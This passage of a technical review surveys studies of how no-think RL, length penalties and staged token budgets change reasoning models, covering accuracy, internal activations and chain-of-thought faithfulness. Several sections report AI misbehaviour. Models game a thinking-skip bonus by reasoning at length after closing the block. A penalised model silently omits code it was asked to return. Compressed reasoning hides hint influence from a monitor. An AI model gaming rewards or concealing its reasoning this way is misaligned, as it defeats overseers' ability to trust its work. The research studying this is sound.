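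RL acted through the same heads. Zhu and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with the same head's output from the trained model. A single head in layer 18 of the 8B model reproduced 44 percent of the shift, and that head had the second-highest attention to the empty block. The result was the same on 60 texts they hadn't used to find it. The effects of different heads overlap, so their percentages need not add up to 100. The models only processed fixed texts, so this experiment traces the shift in activations but not the gain in accuracy.

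Adding one word after the empty thinking block can bring reasoning back without any training. When Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added "Okay" in *Mid-Think*, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 rose from 21.3 to 55.3 percent, compared with 71.6 percent in think mode. The gain was larger than Zhu and colleagues got from RL. These models' reasoning usually begins with "Okay". In a model whose training examples began with "We need", the word "We" triggered reasoning instead, so the models seem to learn the trigger from their training data.

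### A second team and other training methods

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied the same effect in two Qwen3 models and in MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from another developer. They used 120 competition problems with 16 responses to each, a much larger sample than in the patching experiment. Their direction is the average activation over the original model's think-mode responses minus the average over its no-think responses.

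For Qwen3-8B, GRPO raised accuracy in no-think mode from 0.178 to 0.472. Adding the direction to the untrained model's activations during generation raised it to 0.451, nearly the same gain without changing the weights. Liu and Honavar then measured how far training had moved each model along this direction and subtracted that amount during generation. The GRPO model's accuracy fell to 0.349, which removed 42 percent of its gain. Subtracting the drift along a random direction instead left accuracy at 0.455.

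They also used a stricter control, a direction based on the clean solution that the model writes after thinking. If training had taught the models to answer better directly, one would expect them to shift in this direction. The Qwen3 models hardly did, and subtracting this small shift barely lowered the 8B model's accuracy (0.459). Adding the direction to the untrained model halved its response length and slightly lowered its accuracy.

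In nine trained models that had improved and moved towards think mode, the subtraction removed between 42 and 79 percent of the accuracy gain. Some of that loss could come from general damage to the models, because they also repeated themselves more. But the loss was still 91 percent as large when Liu and Honavar counted only responses that ended normally. Two other models had moved away from think mode during training and become less accurate. The same subtraction moved them back towards think mode, and both improved slightly.

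This procedure removed 42 percent of the gain in Qwen3-8B, while the patching of Zhu and colleagues removed 75 percent. Liu and Honavar subtracted one constant vector at one layer, which probably misses some of the leakage. Zhu and colleagues replaced eight directions at 35 layers, token by token, which may also have removed useful changes unrelated to thinking, since even their high-variance control removed 22 percent. Both results support a large contribution from think mode, but neither gives an exact share.

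The part that survives may not be new ability either, as Liu and Honavar point out, because other forms of leakage could lie outside the direction they measured. Still, there are some signs that RL did more than turn existing reasoning back on. The GRPO model used about 9,300 tokens per response, while the steered original used 14,600 for slightly lower accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' steering experiment, an untrained model with about as many reflection words as the trained one scored 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. RL seems to have taught the models to reason more efficiently, which a cap of around 8,000 tokens would encourage. Testing whether this goes beyond what think mode can already do would require comparing the RL-trained models with think mode at equal token budgets.

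Leakage also occurred with methods other than RL. Liu and Honavar trained models in no-think mode by SFT on written reasoning, and at similar accuracy these had moved more than twice as far towards think mode as the GRPO models. In a third method, self-distillation, the model learned from a frozen copy of itself, with training responses capped at 1,024 tokens. One version of Qwen3-8B trained this way still averaged 13,800 tokens per response when tested. A tight cap during training therefore doesn't guarantee short responses later, at least when the method doesn't penalise a response for being cut off.

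### Why the reward favors think-like responses

The reward contained no term for reflection or length, so Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the GRPO advantages. They sampled 20 responses from the original 8B model to each of 256 training questions and divided them into groups of five. If only one response in a group is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.79 and each wrong one gets −0.45. If four are correct, each gets 0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. (The loan example had 2 and −0.5 instead of 1.79 and −0.45 because it divided by the group size when computing the standard deviation, while this calculation divides by the group size minus one.)

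The largest advantages therefore go to correct answers on hard questions, and these answers also tended to be more think-like. Correct responses from groups with one right answer had a think win rate of 57.8 percent against the whole sample, compared with 40.5 percent for those from groups with four right answers. But this compares responses to different questions. Because the advantages in each group add up to zero, the contrast within a group matters more for the update. Within groups, correct responses were also more think-like than wrong ones, by 5.9 percentage points in the hardest groups and by 1.6 to 2.5 points in the others.

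To test whether such small differences are enough to change the model, Zhu and colleagues computed a single GRPO update from these responses and then measured $\alpha$.

| Weights given to the responses | Change in α |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| Equal weight for every response | +0.0006 |

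The shuffled version keeps the same responses and advantages but pairs them at random. Since it doesn't move the model towards think mode, the movement in the unshuffled version must depend on *which* responses were correct. The test covers only the first step of training, and judging by the −0.0022, chance alone can produce changes almost a third as large as the main effect.

The explanation fits the formula for longer outputs, under which a written step becomes more likely if it raises the chance of a right answer. Checking one's work often raises that chance in competition mathematics. An empty thinking block doesn't change this incentive, because the model can do the same checking after the block.

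### Hidden reasoning and the caps against it

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that even without further training, hybrid models only partially suppress reasoning in no-think mode. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that visible reasoning with thinking disabled varied greatly with the type of answer: it was least common on yes-or-no tasks and most common on open-ended ones, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed it in 99.9 percent of responses. Strict instructions to give only the answer suppressed some of this reasoning but lowered average accuracy on open-ended tasks by about 15 percentage points across five models.

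This becomes a problem when developers pay a model to skip its thinking. *AdaptThink*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), trains a model to choose between thinking and answering directly. For a response $y$ to question $x$, the advantage is

$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{first token closes the thinking block}] + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer, $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average reward on that question, and $\delta$ is now a small bonus. The bonus should make the model skip thinking only where that costs less accuracy than $\delta$. On the 2024 AIME, skipping cost the untrained 1.5B model 15 points (14.0 percent compared with 29.4), so with $\delta = 0.05$ it should generally keep thinking.

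The bonus depends only on the first token, so a model can close the block at once, reason at length in its answer, and still earn both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, treat this as reward hacking, meaning earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. They found an extreme case in the first stage of an earlier method, AutoThink. On the 2024 AIME, its supposedly non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses.

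*AdaptThink* counters this with a lower token cap on non-thinking responses, the same for every question. Gan and colleagues argue that no single cap can work, because long-winded reasoning about an easy sum may take fewer tokens than a plain solution to a competition problem. They set a separate cap for each question. A think-mode response ends with a clean solution after the thinking, and the cap is twice the average length of these solutions, or 1,000 tokens if the model produced no think-mode response to that question.

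A non-thinking response within the cap earns 2 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Any response over the cap earns −2, even if it is correct. Thinking responses earn 1 or 0. Without the cap and its penalty, the share of non-thinking responses with words such as "wait" rose from 3.9 percent at step 100 to 94.2 percent at step 500. With the cap and penalty, the share was 5.1 percent at step 500.

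Across five mathematics tests, the 1.5B model's overall accuracy rose from 37.0 to 41.0 percent while it used less than half as many tokens. But the trained model seldom used the non-thinking mode, especially on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, it skipped thinking in 1.7 percent of responses, compared with 44.2 percent for *AdaptThink* with its default bonus. Since the cap stopped it from reasoning at length in its answer, it usually kept reasoning in the thinking block. A 7B model trained the same way skipped thinking more often, in 14.3 percent of responses, perhaps because it could solve more of the problems directly.

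Gan and colleagues report that another method, Thinkless, used SFT to establish the two response styles before RL. Its non-thinking responses were the shortest of all, but it needed about two million SFT examples, about 50 times the size of the RL dataset, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was only around 10 percent after the SFT stage.

*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the modes inside the network, giving each its own copy of the small neural networks that follow attention in each layer, and trains the model by SFT. Compared with ordinary SFT on a 4B model, this cut reflection words in no-think mode from 6.01 to 0.35 per response on the 2024 AIME and raised accuracy from 35.3 to 44.7 percent. The starting model, which could reason freely, had scored 63.3 percent. The separated no-think mode still averaged 4,101 tokens, so it was still writing out solutions.

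### Nominal limits and one-token answers

All this evidence comes from models that could write out their work. It makes reactivation the best explanation for much of the gain under a nominal limit, but it doesn't show what happens when the answer must be a single token. Under an exact-match reward, a response that starts with "wait" gets no reward, so the pressure toward longer responses that Zhu and colleagues identified in the advantages would disappear. The activations might still move along the think direction if doing so helps the model compute an answer in one pass. Measuring $\alpha$ in a hybrid model before and after direct-answer RL would test this.

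The bank's yes-or-no question probably lies between these cases. If the bank trained a Qwen3 model in no-think mode and rewarded only the final decision, the model might keep its answers short, or it might gradually start writing assessments of each applicant.

A shift of 0.56 is a large internal change, but it isn't a change in belief. The think direction separates two ways of responding to the same text, not true statements from false ones, and none of these studies tested what the models believed. The shift could also mislead someone testing beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs change as it reasons, so a probe for the risk of default might give a different reading after no-think RL merely because the model is now closer to think mode. To check for this, one can apply the same probe to the original model as it reads the same text with the thinking block open.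 If the risk estimate moves by a similar amount, the training may have changed only the mode.

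## Length penalties and shrinking token budgets

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that ordinary RL gives a correct answer the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Length penalties and token budgets change this while leaving room for a chain of thought. Researchers have mostly measured the effects on accuracy, response length and the content of the reasoning, so the evidence on beliefs is indirect.

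### A reward that falls with length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave each response the reward

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \mu}{s}$$

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same question. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps $z$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, even a very long correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one, which gets 0 at any length.

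Suppose the bank's model writes five assessments of one applicant. Four reach the right decision, after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, so $\mu$ is 3,000 and $s$ is about 1,871. The table uses $\alpha = 0.4$. As in Arora and Zanette's method, the advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward of the other four.

| Response | z | σ(z) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the wrong response |
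|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −1.07 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.53 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| Wrong | – | – | 0 | −0.80 | – |

The last column shows a group in which every response is correct. Such a group would give no training signal without a length penalty, so the penalty trains the model on length alone and makes the longest response less likely even though it was right. Easy questions produce most of these groups, which is probably one reason penalties shorten answers to easy questions the most.

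GRPO would also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. In an all-correct group, every difference in reward is proportional to $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ cancels out. The 6,000-token response would get an advantage of −1.59 whether $\alpha$ was 0.4 or 0.05. Arora and Zanette therefore left the division out. When they put it back, responses shrank quickly and training accuracy dropped sharply.

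They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's output and trained it for only 100 RL steps on about 3,200 mathematics problems. Each table cell gives the average response length in tokens and the accuracy.

| | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626; 92.6% | 4,044; 93.3% | 13,173; 55.7% |
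| α = 0 | 1,346; 93.6% | 3,340; 92.7% | 11,725; 53.7% |
| α = 0.1 | 813; 91.7% | 2,824; 92.1% | 10,893; 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249; 88.9% | 1,978; 88.3% | 9,209; 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106; 82.3% | 1,719; 83.3% | 9,832; 51.3% |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, responses became 85 percent shorter on school problems and 30 percent shorter on the AIME. The penalty caused only part of this, since responses also got shorter without it, at $\alpha = 0$. The AIME scores come from only 30 problems with ten responses each, so differences of a few points mean little.

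On some tasks, a length penalty also improves accuracy. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained a 7B model on a task about stories with two possible answers, subtracting an amount proportional to length from the reward. The model became more accurate and more concise. The loan decision also has two possible answers, though it may need more steps.

Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting, where training can give any response any probability, independently of the others. The best policy in that setting never produces a wrong response, because wrong responses get no reward, and it always produces the shortest correct response, which for most questions is the bare answer. Fully optimising even this mild penalty would therefore have the same result as direct-answer RL, with an answer stored for every question. Real training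 stops far short of that, presumably because it is brief and the network usually needs the written steps to find the answer.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports that training can be more stable when the length penalty applies only to correct responses. This is likely because, if wrong responses were penalized too, training would reinforce the shortest wrong response in any group with no correct ones.

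### A budget tightened in stages

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hard token budget, so a response cut off before its answer gets no reward. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the five loan assessments would get rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the 1,000-token assessment would have no advantage over the 3,000-token one. The budget is also the same for every question, so it affects hard questions most, whereas Arora and Zanette's penalty compares a response only with other answers to the same question.

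If a model's responses average 10,000 tokens, a 2,000-token budget would at first cut off most of them, so Hou and colleagues also tried lowering the budget in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens. Each stage started from the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth. The table shows average accuracy and response length on four mathematics tests.

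| Model | Before | Straight to 2,000 | In three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5B | 56.8%; 10,355 | 56.9%; 4,650 | 57.4%; 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 65.7%; 5,914 | 61.7%; 3,429 | 63.2%; 3,370 |
| QwQ, 32B | 85.6%; 8,763 | 82.7%; 4,824 | 82.4%; 4,494 |

Staging helped the two small models but not QwQ. The model in the first row showed no loss of accuracy from shortening, but it had never had RL, so ordinary gains from RL may have masked one. DeepScaleR, which is the same model after RL, did lose accuracy.

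Accuracy losses under a token limit don't prove that the missing tokens were necessary. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, attribute the losses to poor optimization rather than to the use of a crude cutoff. After changes that included how their RL procedure normalized rewards and selected questions, they cut output length by more than 70 percent and still exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods.

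After all three stages of training in *ThinkPrune*, R1-Distill still averaged 5,631 tokens on the AIME, compared with 1,938 on MATH-500, so it hadn't simply learned to stop at 2,000 tokens. Its reasoning had also changed. Per 1,000 tokens, it used expressions of hesitation such as "wait" and "hold on" much less often, announced double-checking slightly less often, and used words such as "therefore" slightly more often.

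Hou and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks four miles every third day and wants to walk as little as possible in February. With its thinking cut off at 2,000 tokens, the original model used 453 tokens to understand the problem and answered 40 miles. The trained model used 166, which left enough tokens to consider a later starting day, and correctly answered 36.

### Too short and too long

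One might expect a length penalty to hinder a model that is still learning to reason and to help one that already reasons well. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, provide some evidence on this. They trained the 1.5B R1-Distill model, the hybrid Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet gone through Qwen3's reasoning training. They varied the strength of several penalties, including Arora and Zanette's. For all three models they used one called ALP, with the reward

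$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta \cdot \text{length} \cdot \max\!\left(\text{acc},\ \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

where acc is the share of the $G$ responses to the question that are right. In a group of eight, each token costs eight times as much on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once.

In most settings, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Even the base model followed this pattern on the 2024 AIME, where the best penalised version scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens per response and the unpenalised version scored 19.5 percent with over 12,000. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for two models, from 13.3 to 21.5 percent for the base model and from 27.4 to 35.6 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. R1-Distill, which already reasoned at length, was most accurate at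 a moderate length on all four tests. The expectation is therefore partly right, but the difficulty of the questions seems to matter at least as much as how well the model already reasons.

To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each question and found the most common answer, the mode. They measured how often the mode was correct and how many samples departed from it:

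$$\text{mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big(1 - p_q^{\text{mode}}\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of samples that give the most common answer to question $q$. If 10 of 16 samples give that answer, the question contributes 6/16, or 0.375.

Models with very short responses failed because they had not converged on an answer, so their sampled answers often varied and the most common one was wrong more often. With very long responses, the most common answer was right more often than at any other length, but more of the individual samples differed from it. Accuracy still declined with very long responses when the test limit was raised from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so truncation was not the cause.

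A penalty can therefore raise a model's score by making its answers more consistent, even if its most common answer becomes slightly less reliable. If the most common answer is a rough guide to what the model represents as true, the higher score doesn't mean that the model has gained knowledge.

Nohara and colleagues also tried leaving the longest responses out of each update instead of penalising them. Responses grew longer, perhaps because the model no longer received a negative signal for long wrong answers. The Skywork developers had a similar problem when they masked responses that exceeded their length cap.

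### What carried over from penalised mathematics

In early 2026, two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, looked for side effects of length penalties on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 2,400 mathematics problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward, and shortened its responses to as little as 15 percent of their original length. For some tests they also trained an 8B model from Nvidia.

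In one test, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant". Before training, it checked the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. After 100 training steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, it was right 84 percent of the time. In half of the failures, it checked whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. It did this from the start of its reasoning, so these failures weren't caused by stopping too early. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is only about 2.3 standard errors. The baseline was also the original model, rather than one given the same RL without a penalty.

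In a programming test, the model took a more selective shortcut. It had to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the whole revised program. The most heavily penalised version made the change correctly but often left out the rest of the class after that point. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, performance recovered completely. This showed that the model had been omitting code that only needed copying. Its reasoning contained no mention of the omission.

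Other effects were small. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models refused more often in a few blunt words and less often with an explanation, but the overall compliance rate barely changed. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, ratings from a judge model showed no clear difference in false claims, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

The most surprising result was that the model's chain of thought was faithful more often after training with a length penalty, meaning that it revealed what actually led to the answer. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When the hint changed the answer to the suggested one, they counted the reasoning as faithful if it used the hint as a reason. The increase in faithfulness was roughly proportional to how much the model's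 mathematics responses had shrunk.

Shorter responses might simply be more faithful in any model. To check this, the researchers sorted the responses into bins by length and calculated the rate that the new lengths alone would predict:

$$F_{\text{predicted}} = \sum_b p_{\text{trained}}(b)\, f_{\text{original}}(b)$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}(b)$ is the share of the trained model's responses in length bin $b$, and $f_{\text{original}}(b)$ is the original model's faithfulness rate in that bin. In the most strongly penalised version, the change in response lengths didn't account for about 59 percent of the increase. The other 41 percent is consistent with an effect of length but doesn't establish one.

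The researchers then looked for an internal cause. They subtracted the average activations on unfaithful responses from those on faithful ones, hoping to find a direction that training had strengthened. The vector could classify new responses, and adding it to the activations could make the model more faithful, but subtracting it didn't make the model less faithful. Its readings on the mathematics responses from training also fell outside the range seen on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspected that the vector represented talking about the hint rather than faithfulness, and they abandoned the attempt.

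The MATS researchers' main result contradicts a later version of Arora and Zanette's paper, which reported that length penalties make reasoning less faithful. That version used a test that searched the text for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". A model passes this test but fails the MATS researchers' stricter one if it writes that the professor prefers A, says it must decide for itself, and then answers A. The MATS researchers nearly reproduced the earlier decline when they counted mentions, but found an increase when they applied the stricter test to the same trained models. Both findings can be true if penalised models mention hints less often overall but more often admit to relying on them. The hint's position in the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

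More recent evidence again points towards less transparency. NeuronFeed's *Length Penalties in AI Reasoning Models Reduce Transparency Without Stopping Bias* summarises a July 2026 study of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, in which the models mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often when their reasoning was compressed. The hints still influenced the answers almost as much. To control for length, the experimenters deleted random sentences from the full reasoning, and the hints still appeared much less often in the compressed reasoning than in this shortened text. This control may be too demanding, because a hint mentioned several times in a long text can easily survive random deletions. But a monitoring system also detected the hints less often, with its detection rate falling from 69 to 49 percent for the larger model, so I would not count on length penalties to make reasoning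 more transparent.

### Better reasoning or earlier stopping

If a model with shorter reasoning gives better answers under a deadline, each token may have become more useful, or the model may just finish in time more often. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated these explanations for prompts and built-in effort settings, though not for models trained with different length penalties. They ran each question under two conditions, cut both runs at the same number of tokens and read off the answer. If a run had already finished, they used its completed answer. They then divided the pairs of runs according to which had finished. The total difference in accuracy is

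$$\Delta = \sum_k P(k)\,\Delta_k$$

where $k$ stands for one of four cases (neither run finished, both finished, or only one of the two did), $P(k)$ is how often it occurs and $\Delta_k$ is the average difference within it. Only the pairs in which neither run has finished can show that unfinished reasoning itself has improved.

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to have low, medium and high effort settings. When lower-effort runs stopped on their own, their answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than answers from high-effort reasoning cut to the same length. With a fixed cutoff of 512 tokens, however, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and no difference within those pairs was clearly different from zero. High-effort runs could still be more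 accurate when allowed to finish.

Stating a token limit in the prompt shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning by 12 to 17 percent but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same cutoff. The size of the limit had little effect on length. On one set of science questions, the median rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens as the stated limit went from 512 to 16,384. A classifier could predict the stated limit from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, but mostly failed once the model had begun reasoning.

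Asking the model to be concise and reach a usable answer early worked better. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, this instruction raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7 to 63.5 percent. Accuracy was 2.7 points higher even among pairs of runs where neither finished, so the instruction improved the reasoning as well as the timing. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was no longer clear.

Finishing a run also makes a model look more certain. In 21 to 36 percent of the completed lower-effort runs, gpt-oss gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000. It did so in 0.2 to 12 percent of the high-effort runs cut at the same length. An experimenter who measures beliefs through answer probabilities could therefore mistake the effect of finishing for a firmer belief.

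### Strategy, knowledge or stopping point

The spelling test is good evidence that a mild limit can change which strategy a model uses by default. The old strategy still seems to have been available, because the penalised model went back to checking word by word when the researchers told it to think step by step.

There is much less evidence of a change in knowledge. Hou and colleagues tested R1-Distill on general knowledge after training it only on mathematics. Its responses on MMLU became 56 percent shorter, while its accuracy went from 49.1 to 48.3 percent. On MMLU-Pro, they became 53 percent shorter, and accuracy went from 39.4 to 39.7 percent. The model had learned to answer more briefly in other subjects too, with little change in factual accuracy. These averages could hide changes on individual questions, but they give no reason to think that the training substantially changed the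 model's beliefs.

One result from the MATS study is harder to explain by strategy alone. The researchers gave the penalised model reasoning written by the original model and asked whether the hint had been a significant influence. The penalised model acknowledged the influence more often than the original model did. Because both models read the same text, the difference can't come from shorter or clearer reasoning. The researchers also asked the question in both positive and negative forms to offset any general preference for "yes". The penalty may have changed how the model answers questions about hints, but without a working measure of its internal representations, we can't tell whether those changed too.

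No one seems to have applied Carlon and colleagues' full timing comparison to models trained with different length penalties. Hou and colleagues came closest by forcing their models to answer after a set number of thinking tokens. On MATH-500, the trained R1-Distill needed about half as many tokens as the original to reach similar accuracy, but this comparison doesn't separate cases where the model had finished reasoning from cases where it was cut off.

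If the bank penalised long assessments, its model might judge an applicant's bank statement as a whole instead of reading it line by line, and miss a single defaulted payment. Telling the model to check every line should then restore its earlier accuracy. If it didn't, the penalty would have affected more than the model's strategy.

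## What changes inside models trained with extended reasoning

Without a strict output limit, a model can spend thousands of tokens working towards an answer during training. Researchers who looked inside models trained this way found little change at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They found more change during the reasoning, though it is harder to say what that change consists of.

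### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, number those features differently when trained on different checkpoints. Feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, got round this with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They pooled activations from the original model and all its RL checkpoints, trained a single autoencoder on the pool and froze it. Each feature then stands for the same direction in activation space throughout training, and its drift is

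$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0), \qquad \bar a_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}$$

where $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ is how strongly feature $f$ is active on prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $T$ is the last checkpoint. A positive drift means that RL amplified the feature.

In the main experiment, Du and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time. They measured drift at the last token of the prompt, so the original and trained models had read the same text.

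Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. Other analyses in the same study report drifts of 0.47 and more for single features at layer 27, so the pattern across layers is more trustworthy than the sizes. That pattern agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that weight changes under reasoning RL were larger towards the last layers. The amplified features responded to arithmetic operators, the marks that set off formulas, and breaks between steps. The suppressed features responded more to connecting text and to the things and units mentioned in the problem.

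Du and colleagues call the overall change small, but the autoencoder may have missed some of it. It failed to reconstruct about 52 percent of the variance in the activations, and any change in that part would not appear as drift. "Small" also understates the change in which features were active. By the end of training, 72 percent of the features active in either the original or the trained model were active in both.

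### What the early gain consisted of

The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore measured both strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers in the wrapper, as the reward did, and lenient accuracy, which counts correct answers in any format. They also recorded how often the model used the wrapper. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems.

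| | Strict | Lenient | Wrapper used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| Original model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the rate of wrapper use. If RL had changed only the wrapper rate, strict accuracy would have been about 0.275 × 0.533 = 0.147, which accounts for most of the rise to the actual 0.175. In one example, the original model correctly got the answer, 7, but left out the tags, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

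The last row of the table comes from an intervention. Du and colleagues added the directions of the amplified features to the original model's activations at layer 27, without changing its weights:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} w_f$$

Here $S$ is the set of amplified features, $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. At $\alpha = 10$, the steered model did about as well as the trained one, while random directions produced no similar peak in performance. At $\alpha = 20$, the model broke down and scored zero. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80 percent of the RL gain, though in the table steering slightly outperformed RL.

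Du and colleagues take this as evidence that RL mainly brings out abilities the model already has. The result is good evidence about formatting, but lenient accuracy had risen by only about four problems out of 120, so there was hardly any gain in reasoning for the steering to reproduce.

The first run had levelled off because its learning rate, the size of each update, was scheduled to shrink towards zero. When Du and colleagues restarted from that plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Strict accuracy also reached 0.408, because the model now used the wrapper 98 percent of the time. The 0.300 seems to be the original model's score, not the score at the plateau, since the wrapper rate listed beside it is only 0.108. If the test again had 120 problems, the gain is 13 problems, or about 1.8 standard errors, so a real improvement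 in reasoning is likely but not certain.

Formatting features changed first, with about 86 percent of the total amplification taking place in the first 50 steps, and features related to reasoning changed later. Du and colleagues identified a small group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a comparable group of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. Yet activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 0.06 of the roughly 0.34 gain. The trained model kept these features active during a response, whereas they faded in the original model. A measurement taken at the end of the prompt can't detect this difference.

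### Following the model through its reasoning

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, took their readings inside the chain of thought. They compared four base models with versions trained to reason, and recorded the residual stream at the end of every sentence the models wrote. After compressing each reading into a short vector $z_t$, they fitted a statistical model in which the reasoning is always in one of a few hidden states. The current state $s_t$ determines how the vector moves from one sentence to the next:

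$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

$A$ and $b$ take different values in each state, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. The states partly matched recognisable activities. In the smallest reasoning model, one state covered 78 percent of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68 percent of those in which the model checked its work.

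If a model moved between states at random, all the entries in the table would be equal. Harrasse and colleagues measured the average distance from that case, and reasoning training increased it in all four pairs, from 0.39 to 0.61 in the smallest model and from 0.55 to 0.60 in the largest. Differences in accuracy don't explain the change in dynamics, because on school mathematics problems that both 14-billion-parameter versions solved, the reasoning version stayed in one state for an average of 8.65 sentences and the base version for 2.86. When the sentences were shuffled, the fitted model predicted worse than one with a single state, so their order mattered too.

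This evidence is mostly about supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning, because three of the four reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output. The transitions of the fourth, QwQ-32B, changed the least.

The comparison by Harrasse and colleagues also has a confound, because they recorded each model on its own text. A reasoning model writes longer stretches of calculation and checking, so its activations might stay in one state for longer even if the network processed any given text exactly as before. Zhu and colleagues avoided this confound in their study of no-think training by having both models read the same responses.

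Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the states matter by randomly exchanging the fitted dynamics among them, which made the predictions much worse. This confirms that the states differ from one another, but the test changed only the statistical model. In a second test, they intervened on the network itself, pushing the base model's activations every 20 tokens towards the state that the reasoning model would most probably enter next. They used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, the 1.5B model solved 60 percent of 50 school problems and 24 percent of 49 harder ones at least once in eight new attempts. An 8B model solved 46 percent of a similar set of school problems and 33 percent of a similar set of harder ones.

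The model would have solved some of these problems without any intervention. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, it has a 43 percent chance of failing eight times in a row ($0.9^8$) and then a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts. The baseline is zero because the researchers selected problems the model had already failed eight times. Eight fresh attempts by the unmodified model would have given a fair baseline, and pushes in random directions would have shown whether the particular states mattered.

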